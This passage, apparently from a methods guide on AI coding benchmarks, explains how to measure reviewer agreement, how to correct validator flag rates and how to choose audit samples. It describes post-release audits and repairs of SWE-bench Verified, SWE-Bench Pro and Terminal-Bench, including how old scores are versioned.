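Most constraints that reach expert review should be sound, so ratings will normally be lopsided, which can make kappa low even when raters mostly agree. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, ratings of one quality matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet weighted kappa was −0.11, which is worse than chance. Fourteen items would be enough to produce these figures if one rater gave two 4s, the other gave one 4 to a different item, and all the other ratings were 5s.

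Researchers disagree about whether to trust raw agreement or kappa when one label dominates. In *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026), results for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models agreed in 95.1% of 7,763 cases. Chance alone would have produced 93.0% agreement, so kappa was only 0.29, which the paper treats as the more trustworthy figure. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of online comments about harm from AI, treats low kappas as an artefact. Its kappa fell to zero wherever one annotator gave every item the same label. The study also reports raw agreement and Gwet's AC1, a statistic that estimates chance agreement differently and stays high when one label dominates.

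AC1 is a poor choice for judging a validator, however. The invented validator from the start, which agreed with experts on 174 of 200 constraints and found 12 of the 20 defects, had a kappa of 0.41 and has an AC1 of 0.83. A validator that flagged nothing would have a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.89, so AC1 ranks the useless validator higher, while kappa ranks the two correctly. Two experts who both pass nearly everything may also have a high AC1, which fairly describes how often they agree but is no evidence that either would notice a defect.

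Neither statistic can make up for a sample with almost no defects. Builders can add constraints with known defects and report the share that each reviewer catches. They should exclude these added constraints from any estimate of how common defects are.

Comparing models by kappa can also mislead. *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery* compared three models' classifications with an expert consensus. The models matched the consensus almost equally often, between 50.6% and 51.8% of the time, but their weighted kappas ranged from 0.08 to 0.19 because they used the rating scale differently. Gemini 3 Pro was behind Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the researchers grouped the five scores into three categories one way, and ahead when they grouped them another way. Benchmark builders who turn 1-to-5 ratings into "sound" and "defective" face the same problem,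 so they should choose the cut-off before seeing the results and publish the original ratings.

### Correcting a flag rate

A validator's flag rate is often the only estimate of how many items in a benchmark are defective, but it mixes real defects with false flags and leaves out the defects that the validator missed. If builders know the validator's recall and false-flag rate, they can correct for both. The flags consist of the defective items it catches and the sound items it wrongly flags:

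$$\text{flag rate} = \text{true rate} \times \text{recall} + (1 - \text{true rate}) \times \text{false-flag rate}$$

Solving for the true rate gives:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flag rate} - \text{false-flag rate}}{\text{recall} - \text{false-flag rate}}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for results that depend on a language model's verdicts.

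The two-model panel that Aggarwal and Hu tested flagged 23.4% of SWE-bench Verified as overspecified. Its recall on the held-out tasks was 89.3% and its false-flag rate was 4.3%. Correcting for both kinds of error gives a rate of (23.4 − 4.3) / (89.3 − 4.3), or about 22.5%. The correction is small because missed defects lower the flag rate by about 2.4 points, while false flags raise it by about 3.3.

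This validator's false flags and missed defects cancel out when about 28% of tasks are defective. Its flag rate is higher than the true defect rate below that level and lower above it, so a builder can't assume that an uncorrected flag rate is a cautious estimate.

The corrected rate is also less certain than it looks, because recall and the false-flag rate are estimated from a limited number of tasks. Lee and colleagues describe a method that accounts for this, and it gives a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 28%, compared with the 20% to 27% that Aggarwal and Hu give for the flag rate alone. The false-flag rate, which Aggarwal and Hu measured on only 94 sound tasks, contributes about six times as much variance as recall does, so extra labels would help most on sound tasks. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten items of each kind first and using the results to decide how to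 divide the remaining labels.

The formula assumes that recall and the false-flag rate are the same on the benchmark as on the validation set. The share of defective tasks can differ, and 54% of the validation tasks were defective, far more than in SWE-bench Verified. The assumption may not hold, because Aggarwal and Hu validated the panel only on clear cases. The same flags would imply that only 11% of tasks are overspecified if the false-flag rate on ordinary tasks were 15%, or 34% if recall were 60% instead. Builders should calculate a few such alternatives and report the range.

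The correction breaks down completely in some situations:

- **The flag rate is below the false-flag rate.** The formula then gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces such results with zero, but the upper end of the confidence interval is more informative.
- **Recall is barely higher than the false-flag rate.** *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable. The filter for unclear issues that Badertdinov and colleagues chose had a recall of 10% and a false-flag rate of about 1%. One extra percentage point in its flag rate would raise the estimate by more than 11 points.
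- **The rates describe different units.** *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an LLM judge that monitored agents handling transactions for customers. The judge found about a fifth of the known types of failure, while its flag rate counted single turns of conversation, so the study offers its correction only as an illustration. A benchmark builder would make this mistake by combining a recall measured per task with a flag rate measured per constraint.

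The same judge raised no flags on one set of conversations. Because its recall is so low, this is almost no evidence that the conversations were free of defects.

### How many flags are right

Precision depends on how common defects are, so one benchmark's precision doesn't apply to another, even if its recall and false-flag rate do. The table applies the panel's rates to 1,000 items, with precision calculated before rounding.

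| Share of items that are defective | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54%, as in the validation set | 485 | 19 | 96% |
| 22.5% | 201 | 33 | 86% |
| 5% | 45 | 40 | 52% |
| 1% | 9 | 42 | 17% |

When 5% of items are defective, nearly half the flags are wrong, although the validator is as good as before. When defects are very rare, even a tiny error rate has the same effect. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the example of violations that make up 0.1% of content. A false-flag rate of 0.1% then makes about half the flags false.

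Precision therefore falls as a benchmark improves. A team that removes most of the defects and then reruns the same validator should expect a much larger share of its flags to be false. Rerunning it may still be worthwhile. At a defect rate of 5%, a person would read 85 flagged items instead of all 1,000 and find 45 of the 50 defects. Automatically removing every flagged item would discard 40 sound items along with the 45 defective ones.

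A paper that reports only precision, measured on a set with many defects, makes the validator look better than it will be in use. Recall and the false-flag rate let other builders calculate the precision they should expect.

### How many items to check

Suppose experts check 100 randomly chosen constraints and find no defects. If 3% of all the constraints were defective, a sample of 100 would still contain no defective ones about 5% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, the clean sample therefore rules out only defect rates above about 3%. For any sample with no defects, dividing 3 by the number of constraints checked gives approximately this upper limit.

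Under strict scoring, the share of tasks with at least one bad constraint matters more. The last column assumes seven constraints per task and independent defects.

| Constraints checked, none defective | Highest plausible share of defective constraints | Highest plausible share of affected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 34% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 19% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 2% |

The sample size needed hardly depends on the size of the benchmark, unless the sample covers a large part of it. Checking 100 constraints gives about as precise an estimate for a benchmark with 70,000 constraints as for one with 7,000. No single sample size is right for every benchmark. Builders should first decide what share of affected tasks would be tolerable, given the differences between models that they want to detect, and then calculate the sample size from that share.

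These limits also assume that the experts notice every defect. If they miss 30% of defects, a clean sample of 100 rules out only rates above about 4%.

### Which items to check

Builders can sample individual constraints or whole tasks. Defects tend to cluster within tasks, so seven constraints from one task usually provide less information about the overall defect rate than seven from different tasks. If defects within a task have a correlation of 0.2, 700 constraints, seven from each of 100 tasks, provide about as much information as 320 independent ones.

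Sampling whole tasks, however, lets reviewers see conflicts and duplicates, and lets the builders count affected tasks directly instead of assuming that defects are independent. For example, Zhong and colleagues found no irrelevant or conflicting instructions among 500 instructions from 100 tasks. If their judgements are correct, at most about 3% of tasks should be affected, regardless of how the defects are distributed.

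Confidence intervals must allow for this grouping. Aggarwal and Hu regraded 2,186 patches, but these covered only 108 tasks, and patches for the same task were graded with the same loosened tests. So they drew 108 tasks at random from the 108, allowing repeats, recalculated the share of patches that passed, and did this 10,000 times. Their interval, the middle 95% of the results, ran from 52% to 69%. Treating all the patches as independent would have given 59% to 63%. The method works equally well for constraints within tasks.

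A random sample can also leave rare kinds of constraint almost unchecked. CIFE has 13 categories, so a sample of 100 constraints would average about eight per category. Finding no defects in those eight is compatible with a defect rate of up to 31% in that category. If some categories are more likely to have problems, as security may be, builders can check a fixed number of constraints from each category (a stratified sample). In their checklist for benchmark builders, Cao and colleagues recommend considering such methods and choosing the sample size on statistical grounds.

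The overall defect rate must weight each category by its share of the benchmark. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's constraints concern security. Reviewers check 50 of these and find 10 defects, then check 200 others and find 2. Pooling the results gives 12 defects in 250 constraints, or 4.8%. The correct estimate is 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 1%, or about 2%.

The same weighting applies when builders check samples of both the items a filter rejected and the items it accepted. Suppose a model reviews 7,000 candidate constraints and flags 700. Experts check 200 of the flagged constraints and find that 120 are defective. They also check 630 of the 6,300 unflagged constraints and find that 13 are defective. Scaled up, there are about 420 defective constraints among the flagged ones and 130 among the rest, so recall is 420 / 550, or 76%. Calculating recall from the unweighted sample would give 120 / 133, or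 90%, which is too high because the experts checked two in seven of the flagged constraints but only one in ten of the others.

### A reporting template

A builder can report all this in one table. Three choices make such a table more useful:

1. Give counts as well as percentages, so that readers can calculate whatever statistic they prefer.
2. Report agreement as it was before the reviewers discussed their answers, as *Move Fast and Mend Things* does.
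3. Write "not done" where a check is missing. Cao and colleagues had to treat checks that nobody made and checks that nobody mentioned alike.

Benchmark developers who publish their reviewers' instructions, as OpenAI did for SWE-bench Verified, don't need to describe the procedure at length. The template also has a row for the time and money a benchmark takes, because participants in a survey by Cao and colleagues suggested recording them.

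The right-hand column continues the example of the 7,000 candidates. The benchmark and all its figures are invented, and the ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Items and removals | 1,000 tasks and 7,000 candidate constraints. An LLM validator flagged 700, and the builders removed them all. The other 6,300 went into the benchmark. |
| Reviewers | Three Python developers with 5 to 12 years' experience, none of them an author. Each had an hour of training. Instructions published. |
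| Procedure | Two developers judged each constraint alone and read the task before seeing the reference solution. The third settled disagreements. |
| Sample | 200 of the 700 removed constraints, chosen at random, and all 630 released constraints in 100 random tasks. |
| Agreement before discussion | Both called 104 constraints defective and 674 sound. Each called another 26 defective that the other passed. Exact agreement 94%, unweighted kappa 0.76. |
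| Defects in released constraints | 13 of 630: 6 not atomic, 4 not relevant to the task, 3 not verifiable. |
| Validator accuracy | Recall 76% (66–87%), false-flag rate 4.3% (3.6–5.1%), precision 60% (53–67%), all weighted for sampling. Model version and prompt published. The builders wrote the prompt using other constraints. |
| Sound constraints lost | About 280 of the 700 removed. |
| Checkers | All passed the three-answer acceptance test. On 300 answers that people also graded, the checkers wrongly failed 4 of 220 that met the constraint and wrongly passed 6 of 80 that broke it. |
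| Defects at release | 2.1% of constraints (0.8–3.3%), with at least one in 11 of the 100 tasks (6–19%). The builders repaired the 13 they found, so about 117 probably remain. |
| Evidence that developers want the constraints | Not done. |
| Cost | 60 hours of developers' time and $90 for the model. |
| Data released | Every individual rating with its reason, the removed constraints, and the validator's outputs. |

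## Auditing and repairing benchmarks after release

A benchmark can pass careful review and still have defects. Reviewers miss some, newer models find valid solutions that nobody anticipated, and tasks depend on software that changes. Buchanan and colleagues describe all of these problems in Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose 89 tasks test agents at a computer's command line. Before release, its builders tried to cheat the tests and had people and language models review the tasks. Within months, users had filed more than 50 reports of defects, and the maintainers eventually repaired 28 tasks.

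An audit after release has one advantage over a review before it, which is that models have already attempted the items. The steps are as follows:

1. Select suspicious items, and add a random sample of the others.
2. For each one, read the task text, then the checker, then several failed answers. If many models fail the same condition, trace that condition back to the text.
3. Have several people judge the item separately.
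4. Classify the defect by its cause, such as the text, the checker, the reference solution or the environment.
5. Repair the item or remove it.
6. Rescore the models and publish the result under a new version number.

### Choosing suspicious items

No model can solve an impossible task, so a task that every model fails may be flawed. *RTL-BenchMT* (2026), which maintains benchmarks for hardware-design code, counts the tasks that all tested models fail and confirms by hand which are flawed. After the repairs, GPT-4o's score rose clearly, while Claude 3.7's hardly changed.

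Another warning sign is an item that weaker models pass and stronger ones fail. Suppose a constraint requires a `ValueError` for an empty list, but the checker accepts only that exact type. A careful model might define its own `EmptyListError` as a kind of `ValueError`, which satisfies the constraint and fails the checker. The results for five models could look like this:

| Overall score | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 |
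|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes this checker | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The correlation between passing this item and the overall score is −0.87. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, show why a negative value is suspicious. They assume that a model's average score contains everything the benchmark can reveal about its ability. It follows that the results fit the Rasch model, a standard model in educational testing:

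$$P(\text{model } i \text{ passes item } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - z_j)}}$$

Here θᵢ is the model's ability and zⱼ is the item's difficulty. Greater ability raises the chance of passing every item, so results on any two items should correlate positively with each other and with the total score.

Truong and colleagues ranked the questions in nine benchmarks by their average correlation with the other questions, and experts checked the 50 most suspicious in each. In the best case, 84% of these had real flaws. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the process exposed 16 flawed questions that an earlier revision had missed. One flawed question gives prices in the form $0.25, but the grader accepted $7 as the total and rejected $7.00.

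None of the nine benchmarks involves writing code. The method also needs results from many models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80, from at least ten organizations, but CIFE tested 14 and SWE-IF 31. If the true correlation between a sound constraint and the overall score is 0.3, the measured correlation would be negative by chance about 15% of the time with 14 models, but less than 1% of the time with 70. At the 15% rate, CIFE's 7,000 constraints would produce roughly 1,000 false alarms.

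Sound constraints can also produce negative correlations when a benchmark tests several skills. For example, a model that writes long explanations may do well on documentation constraints and badly on length limits. If every model passes or every model fails an item, its correlation can't be computed because the results don't vary, so builders still need to check universal failures separately.

Checkers that are too lenient are harder to find because nobody investigates answers that pass. Aggarwal and Hu cite *SWE-ABS* (2026), which added stronger tests to SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 submissions. The random sample in step 1 should therefore include some answers that passed.

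### The tasks that o3 kept failing

In February 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, the 500 tasks that remained after its 2024 review. It ran o3, a reasoning model from 2025, 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently. If any of them reported a problem, another team checked it.

Auditors found material defects in 82 of the 138 tasks they reviewed (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation. In another 26, the tests checked behaviour that the description didn't mention. The other seven had miscellaneous problems.

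One of the 49 requires type hints to appear in diagrams that a Pylint tool draws. The tests import a function, `get_annotation`, whose name doesn't appear in the issue. If a model solves the problem without creating that function, the import fails and the tests never run. This flaw is quick to spot in the failed answers because the error message includes the missing function's name.

The other common problem is tests that check for fixes the task description doesn't mention. In one SymPy task, the developers' pull request fixed three separate issues with one mathematical function. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed the issue they were given and failed the tests for the other two.

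The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to all 500 tasks, because OpenAI chose to audit the ones most likely to have unfair tests. It would apply only if the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably were defective as often, which is very unlikely. If the engineers were right about the 82 tasks, at least 82 of the 500, or about 16%, are defective. If 5% of the 362 were also defective, the minimum would be about 20%.

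Selecting tasks to audit by whether models fail them becomes less reliable once models have seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a Django parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly request. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. The task was still unfair to any model that didn't remember this, but an auditor who looked only at GPT-5.2's failures would have skipped it.

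OpenAI also got models from three companies to reproduce fixes or task details from memory. It stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers use SWE-Bench Pro.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

According to Scale Labs, SWE-Bench Pro has 1,865 tasks, 731 of which are in its public set. The best score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of these 731 tasks.

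An automated filter first analyzed the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two separate reviews then covered the flagged tasks. In one, agents explored each project's code, ran tests and studied common failures, which helped them distinguish real omissions from details that nearby code makes clear. The agents repeated this several times per task, and a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. In the other, five trained software engineers reviewed each task. They formed a view from the description, tests and reference solution before they could see the filter's analysis, and referred disagreements for further review.

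The researcher working with agents judged 200 of the 731 tasks broken (27.4%), while the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The engineers' judgments overlapped with the agents' defect category in 74% of the cases where the agents had assigned one, and the engineers more often gave a task several labels. The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little of the requested feature. The engineers chose this as the main problem in about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark), and the agents did so in 30 (4.1%). The agents may have paid more attention to failures, which can't reveal a test that is too lenient.

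A model can pass a task that the engineers called broken. The best model's score of 80.3% is about 587 tasks, so even if it passed all 482 of the other tasks, it must have passed at least 105 of the 249 called broken. Some of these probably have lenient tests that accepted incomplete work. In others, the model may have guessed or remembered the missing detail.

Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the engineers' 34.1% excludes any defective tasks the filter missed. If 10% of those 445 tasks were defective, the total would be about 40%. The engineers also saw only tasks already flagged as suspicious, which may have made them more likely to find fault. Mixing in 100 unflagged tasks, without identifying them, would have addressed both problems.

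Buchanan and colleagues did this kind of check on a smaller scale. They ran their audit agents on 34 random tasks from a draft of Harbor-Index, a collection drawn from 29 benchmarks, and the Harbor-Index maintainers reviewed all 34 by hand. The agents flagged 14 tasks, and the maintainers confirmed 12 of them. But the maintainers found defects that the agents missed, including a wrong reference answer and a grader that could give different results between runs.

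OpenAI concluded that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks were broken and withdrew its February recommendation of the benchmark. It now favours new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for evaluation, because the tests that come with pull requests are meant to confirm one particular change.

### Auto Benchmark Audit

OpenAI's audits each covered one benchmark, while Wang, Bianchi and colleagues audited 168 in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026). In their system, Auto Benchmark Audit, one agent gathers each benchmark's files and lists them in a common format. Another, which runs on Claude Opus 4.7, inspects one task at a time and reports any defect with evidence and a suggested fix.

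In static mode, the auditor reads the task text, the reference answer and the grading code. In trajectory mode, it also reads the record of an agent's attempt and the test output. It assesses whether most of five experienced developers, given only the task text, would produce an answer that the tests accept. A gap is minor if a competent developer could close it with some research, and major if no expertise could close it. Difficulty alone doesn't count as a defect.

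The static audit found major issues in 713 of 5,041 coding tasks (14.1%) and only minor ones in another 14.2%. The overall rate depends heavily on the mix of benchmarks, since individual rates ranged from 0.5% in CPRet (1 in 200 tasks) to 41% in CLEVER (66 in 161).

Experts checked a sample of 56 major findings from static audits of 12 benchmarks, some of which are not about coding, and judged 73% correct and 91% at least partly correct. They also checked a sample of 25 major findings from trajectory audits of SWE-bench Verified and judged 92% correct, though the sample is so small that the true share could be as low as 75%.

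These checks measure precision, not recall, and static mode seems to miss many defective tasks. It reported major problems in only 21 SWE-bench Verified tasks, while OpenAI's engineers had confirmed defects in 82. Even if all 21 were among those 82, it would have found at most 26% of the defective tasks. Including minor findings raises this maximum to 57 of 82, or 70%.

The table compares the audits of both benchmarks. The last row comes from Aggarwal and Hu, whose panel looks only for overspecified tests.

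| Audit | SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks | SWE-Bench Pro, 731 public tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Auto Benchmark Audit, static mode, major only | 21 (4%) | 85 (12%) |
| Auto Benchmark Audit, static mode, major or minor | 57 (11%) | 227 (31%) |
| OpenAI's agents and a researcher | Not done | 200 (27%) |
| OpenAI's engineers | 82 (16%), from 138 reviewed | 249 (34%), from 286 reviewed |
| Two-model panel | 117 (23%) | 258 (35%) |

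The two audits may have flagged different tasks even though their totals are similar. Their definitions also differ, and changing the threshold between minor and major problems more than doubles the first audit's count. A figure for how much of a benchmark is broken is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the standard used.

Across eight benchmarks, trajectory mode rated a share of tasks as major that was about 8.5 percentage points higher than in static mode. On average, static mode gave a major rating to only 53% of the tasks that trajectory mode rated as major. Some problems, such as a changed dependency, appear only when code runs, while others, such as tests that the agent could read, are mainly visible in the files.

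Wang and colleagues also compared their trajectory audit with repairs by Terminal-Bench 2.0's maintainers. They extracted 21 defects from the repairs, leaving out four tasks where the maintainers had changed only resources or the reference solution. The audit found 14 of the 21 defects exactly and three more in part. It also flagged 11 tasks that these repairs didn't cover. The researchers reviewed 11 findings on seven of those tasks and judged eight correct.

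The 67% recall on the maintainers' repairs may be somewhat inflated. Buchanan and colleagues used coding agents, including Claude Code, to help find the defects, and half of the 28 repaired tasks were first identified as defective in that audit. The repairs therefore probably include a large share of defects that such agents can find.

### Why scores rise after a cleanup

Removing all flagged tasks from SWE-bench Verified raised the score of each of the new top 15 submissions by 11 to 13 percentage points, and removing only the tasks with major issues raised scores by 4 to 5 points. Scores would rise even if many of the flags were wrong, so the increase does not measure how much credit submissions had lost to bad tasks.

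Let s be a model's original score, f its score on the flagged tasks alone and r the share of tasks removed. The increase is:

$$\text{Increase} = \frac{r\,(s - f)}{1 - r}$$

If a model scores 75% overall and 40% on flagged tasks, and the flagged tasks make up a fifth of the benchmark, removing them raises its score by 0.2 × 35 / 0.8, or about 9 percentage points. This increase doesn't depend on how many of the flags are correct. Removing the hardest tasks would have the same effect, while removing tasks at random would leave the score about the same on average. Removing tasks with lenient tests usually lowers scores, so a thorough audit could greatly improve a benchmark while barely changing its average score.

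This matters most in trajectory mode, because the auditor can see whether the agent failed. Wang and colleagues tested whether the auditor was simply flagging the tasks that the agent had failed. On most of the benchmarks, trajectory mode flagged about the same share of passed tasks as static mode did, or a larger share. So failure doesn't explain all the extra flags, but they may still fall disproportionately on hard tasks.

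Large changes in rank can also reflect small differences in score. After the broader cleanup of SWE-bench Verified, one submission rose eight places and another fell eight, but the submissions in fourth to fifteenth place then scored between 87.5% and 88.3%, a difference of about three tasks. To test whether the defects caused the changes in rank, auditors could remove unflagged tasks with similar pass rates instead, repeat this many times, and compare the results.

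Evidence that an item was flagged correctly must come from the item itself. An auditor can show that a reasonable answer fails, quote the missing requirement, or ask people who don't know which models passed to confirm the defect.

### Removing, loosening or completing

Once auditors have confirmed a defect, they can remove the item, loosen its checker or add the missing requirement to the text.

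| Response | Suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the item | Items that nobody can repair at a reasonable cost | The benchmark loses hard tasks or rare kinds of requirement |
| Loosen the checker | Details that don't matter to the developer | Wrong answers pass |
| Complete the text | Details that the developer really wants | The text gives away part of the solution or changes the task |

OpenAI's two examples call for different repairs. In the Pylint task, the function's name is irrelevant to users who want type hints in a diagram. Adding `get_annotation` to the text would make the task fair but also reveal part of the original design. Rewriting the tests to inspect the finished diagram would be better, although it takes more work. In the SymPy task, the simplest repair is to delete the tests for the two unmentioned issues. Describing those issues in the text would also be fair, but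 would make the task larger.

When a checker tests for a detail missing from a code constraint, adding the detail to the constraint is often better than loosening the checker. If the checker requires status 404 for a missing product and the constraint's wording is only "gracefully", the builders can write "return 404". Developers do care about the status code, and stating it hardly makes the programming easier. If the builders instead loosened the checker to accept any readable error, the constraint would stay vague and the next reviewer would have to argue about it.

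SWE-Bench Pro Verified, which Zheng, Shang and colleagues released in September 2026, repairs tasks instead of dropping them. According to Aggarwal and Hu, the team collected 119 tasks from the public set that users had reported as faulty and revised 102. In 75 of these, the tests were too narrow because they enforced unstated strings, types, orderings or boundary behaviour. User reports are an easy way to find suspect tasks, but they cover only faults that somebody noticed. Even if all 102 revised tasks were among the 249 that OpenAI's engineers called broken, 147 of the 249 would remain unrevised. The revised tasks may also contain unfair checks that nobody has reported.

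It is still unknown how much completing the text helps. Aggarwal and Hu loosened tests and left that repair to future work. Their results show that loosening is risky, because failed patches began to pass even on some tasks whose tests were probably fair. After loosening a checker, builders should therefore confirm that it accepts at least one reasonable answer it used to reject and still rejects a wrong one.

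Buchanan and colleagues also warn about repairs that treat only the symptom. Some of the fixes that users proposed for Terminal-Bench just relaxed a text pattern until a particular answer passed, without asking what the task was meant to require. The researchers set these rules for their own repairs:

- If the text and the tests disagree, the repaired task must accept every answer that satisfies the text and reject those that don't.
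- If an outside dependency has changed, remove it where possible, and otherwise fix its version.
- If time or memory is too short, allow at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and its tests need.
- If a repair changes a task's difficulty, record the change and don't tune the task back to its old pass rate.

The agents can only propose a repair. An automatic check reruns the reference solution, and a maintainer decides whether to accept the change. This division of work is sensible because the agents' flags matched the final release with a recall of 71.4% and a precision of 57.1% (maintainers repaired 20 of the 35 flagged tasks).

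Of the 28 tasks repaired in Terminal-Bench, 19 were hard, so deleting all 28 would have made the benchmark much easier. OpenAI's 2024 filter, by contrast, removed most of SWE-bench's long tasks. According to Terminal-Bench (2026), every task was solved by at least one model after the repairs, which is good evidence that none was still impossible.

Buchanan and colleagues compared 19 agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and its repaired version, 2.1. The rankings were very similar, with a Spearman correlation of 0.958, but scores changed by up to 12 percentage points and agents moved by up to three places. Five tasks accounted for about 63% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. On each of these five, at most 15% of attempts passed before the repair and over half passed afterwards. The two weakest agents scored lower on the new version. Some repairs made tests stricter, and agents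 that rarely solve hard tasks gain little when one becomes solvable.

### Which old scores still count

A repaired benchmark is a different test, so its scores need a version number. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team adopted a numbering rule that also covers what users should do with old results. The examples in the last column apply the rule to code constraints.

| Number that changes | What the maintainers changed | Old results | Example |
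|---|---|---|---|
| First (3.0.0 to 4.0.0) | Anything that affects the agent's work, such as the prompt, tools or time limit | Run the models again | Replace "gracefully" with "return 404" |
| Second (4.0.0 to 4.1.0) | Only the grading | Grade the saved answers again | Accept subclasses of `ValueError` |
| Third (4.0.0 to 4.0.1) | Nothing that should affect scores | Keep the scores | Correct the documentation |

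Builders can easily confuse changes that require running the models again with changes that only require regrading their saved answers. If builders add "return 404" to the task text and then grade old answers against it, they penalize models for ignoring an instruction they never received. If they only loosen a checker, they can regrade the old answers, because the task text hasn't changed. They can also reuse saved answers when they replace an LLM judge, but they should regrade every model's answers with the new judge, since mixing verdicts from two judges could favour some models.

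Answers can be graded again only if someone saved them. Since version 3.0, the Terminal-Bench team has saved the files that each agent produces and graded them in a separate container, an isolated environment that the agent never touches. For most code constraints, the saved answers are short programs, so storing all of them takes very little space.

Under the Terminal-Bench rule, removing a task changes the first number of the version. When tasks are independent, though, builders who have published results for each item can recalculate old scores without running anything. They should still use a new version number, because scores on the smaller and full sets aren't comparable.

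Version 4.0 removed eight tasks and fixed 19. Only two of the eight had unresolved problems with quality or compatibility. Of the other six, two had become too easy (every model in the latest generation solved them in all five attempts), two had solutions on the public internet, and two were tasks that models refused to attempt. Builders should publish the reason for each removal, because removing easy tasks lowers scores and removing unfair ones raises them. These effects could both be large and still cancel out in the combined score.

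The version record should also include time limits. Buchanan and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in one agent program than in another under the standard limits. Most of the gap disappeared when they allowed 32 times as long, so it mainly reflected a difference in speed.

Some old models can no longer be rerun. Comparing them with new models on only the items that are identical in both versions is safer than converting their old scores with a formula. For Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1, that leaves 61 of the 89 tasks, enough to show a large difference between an old model and a new one but not a small one. Buchanan and colleagues fit a conversion line to their 19 agents, with the new score equal to 2.1 plus 1.04 times the old one. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored more than 7 points above that line, so a converted score could be wrong by more than the gap between leading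 models.
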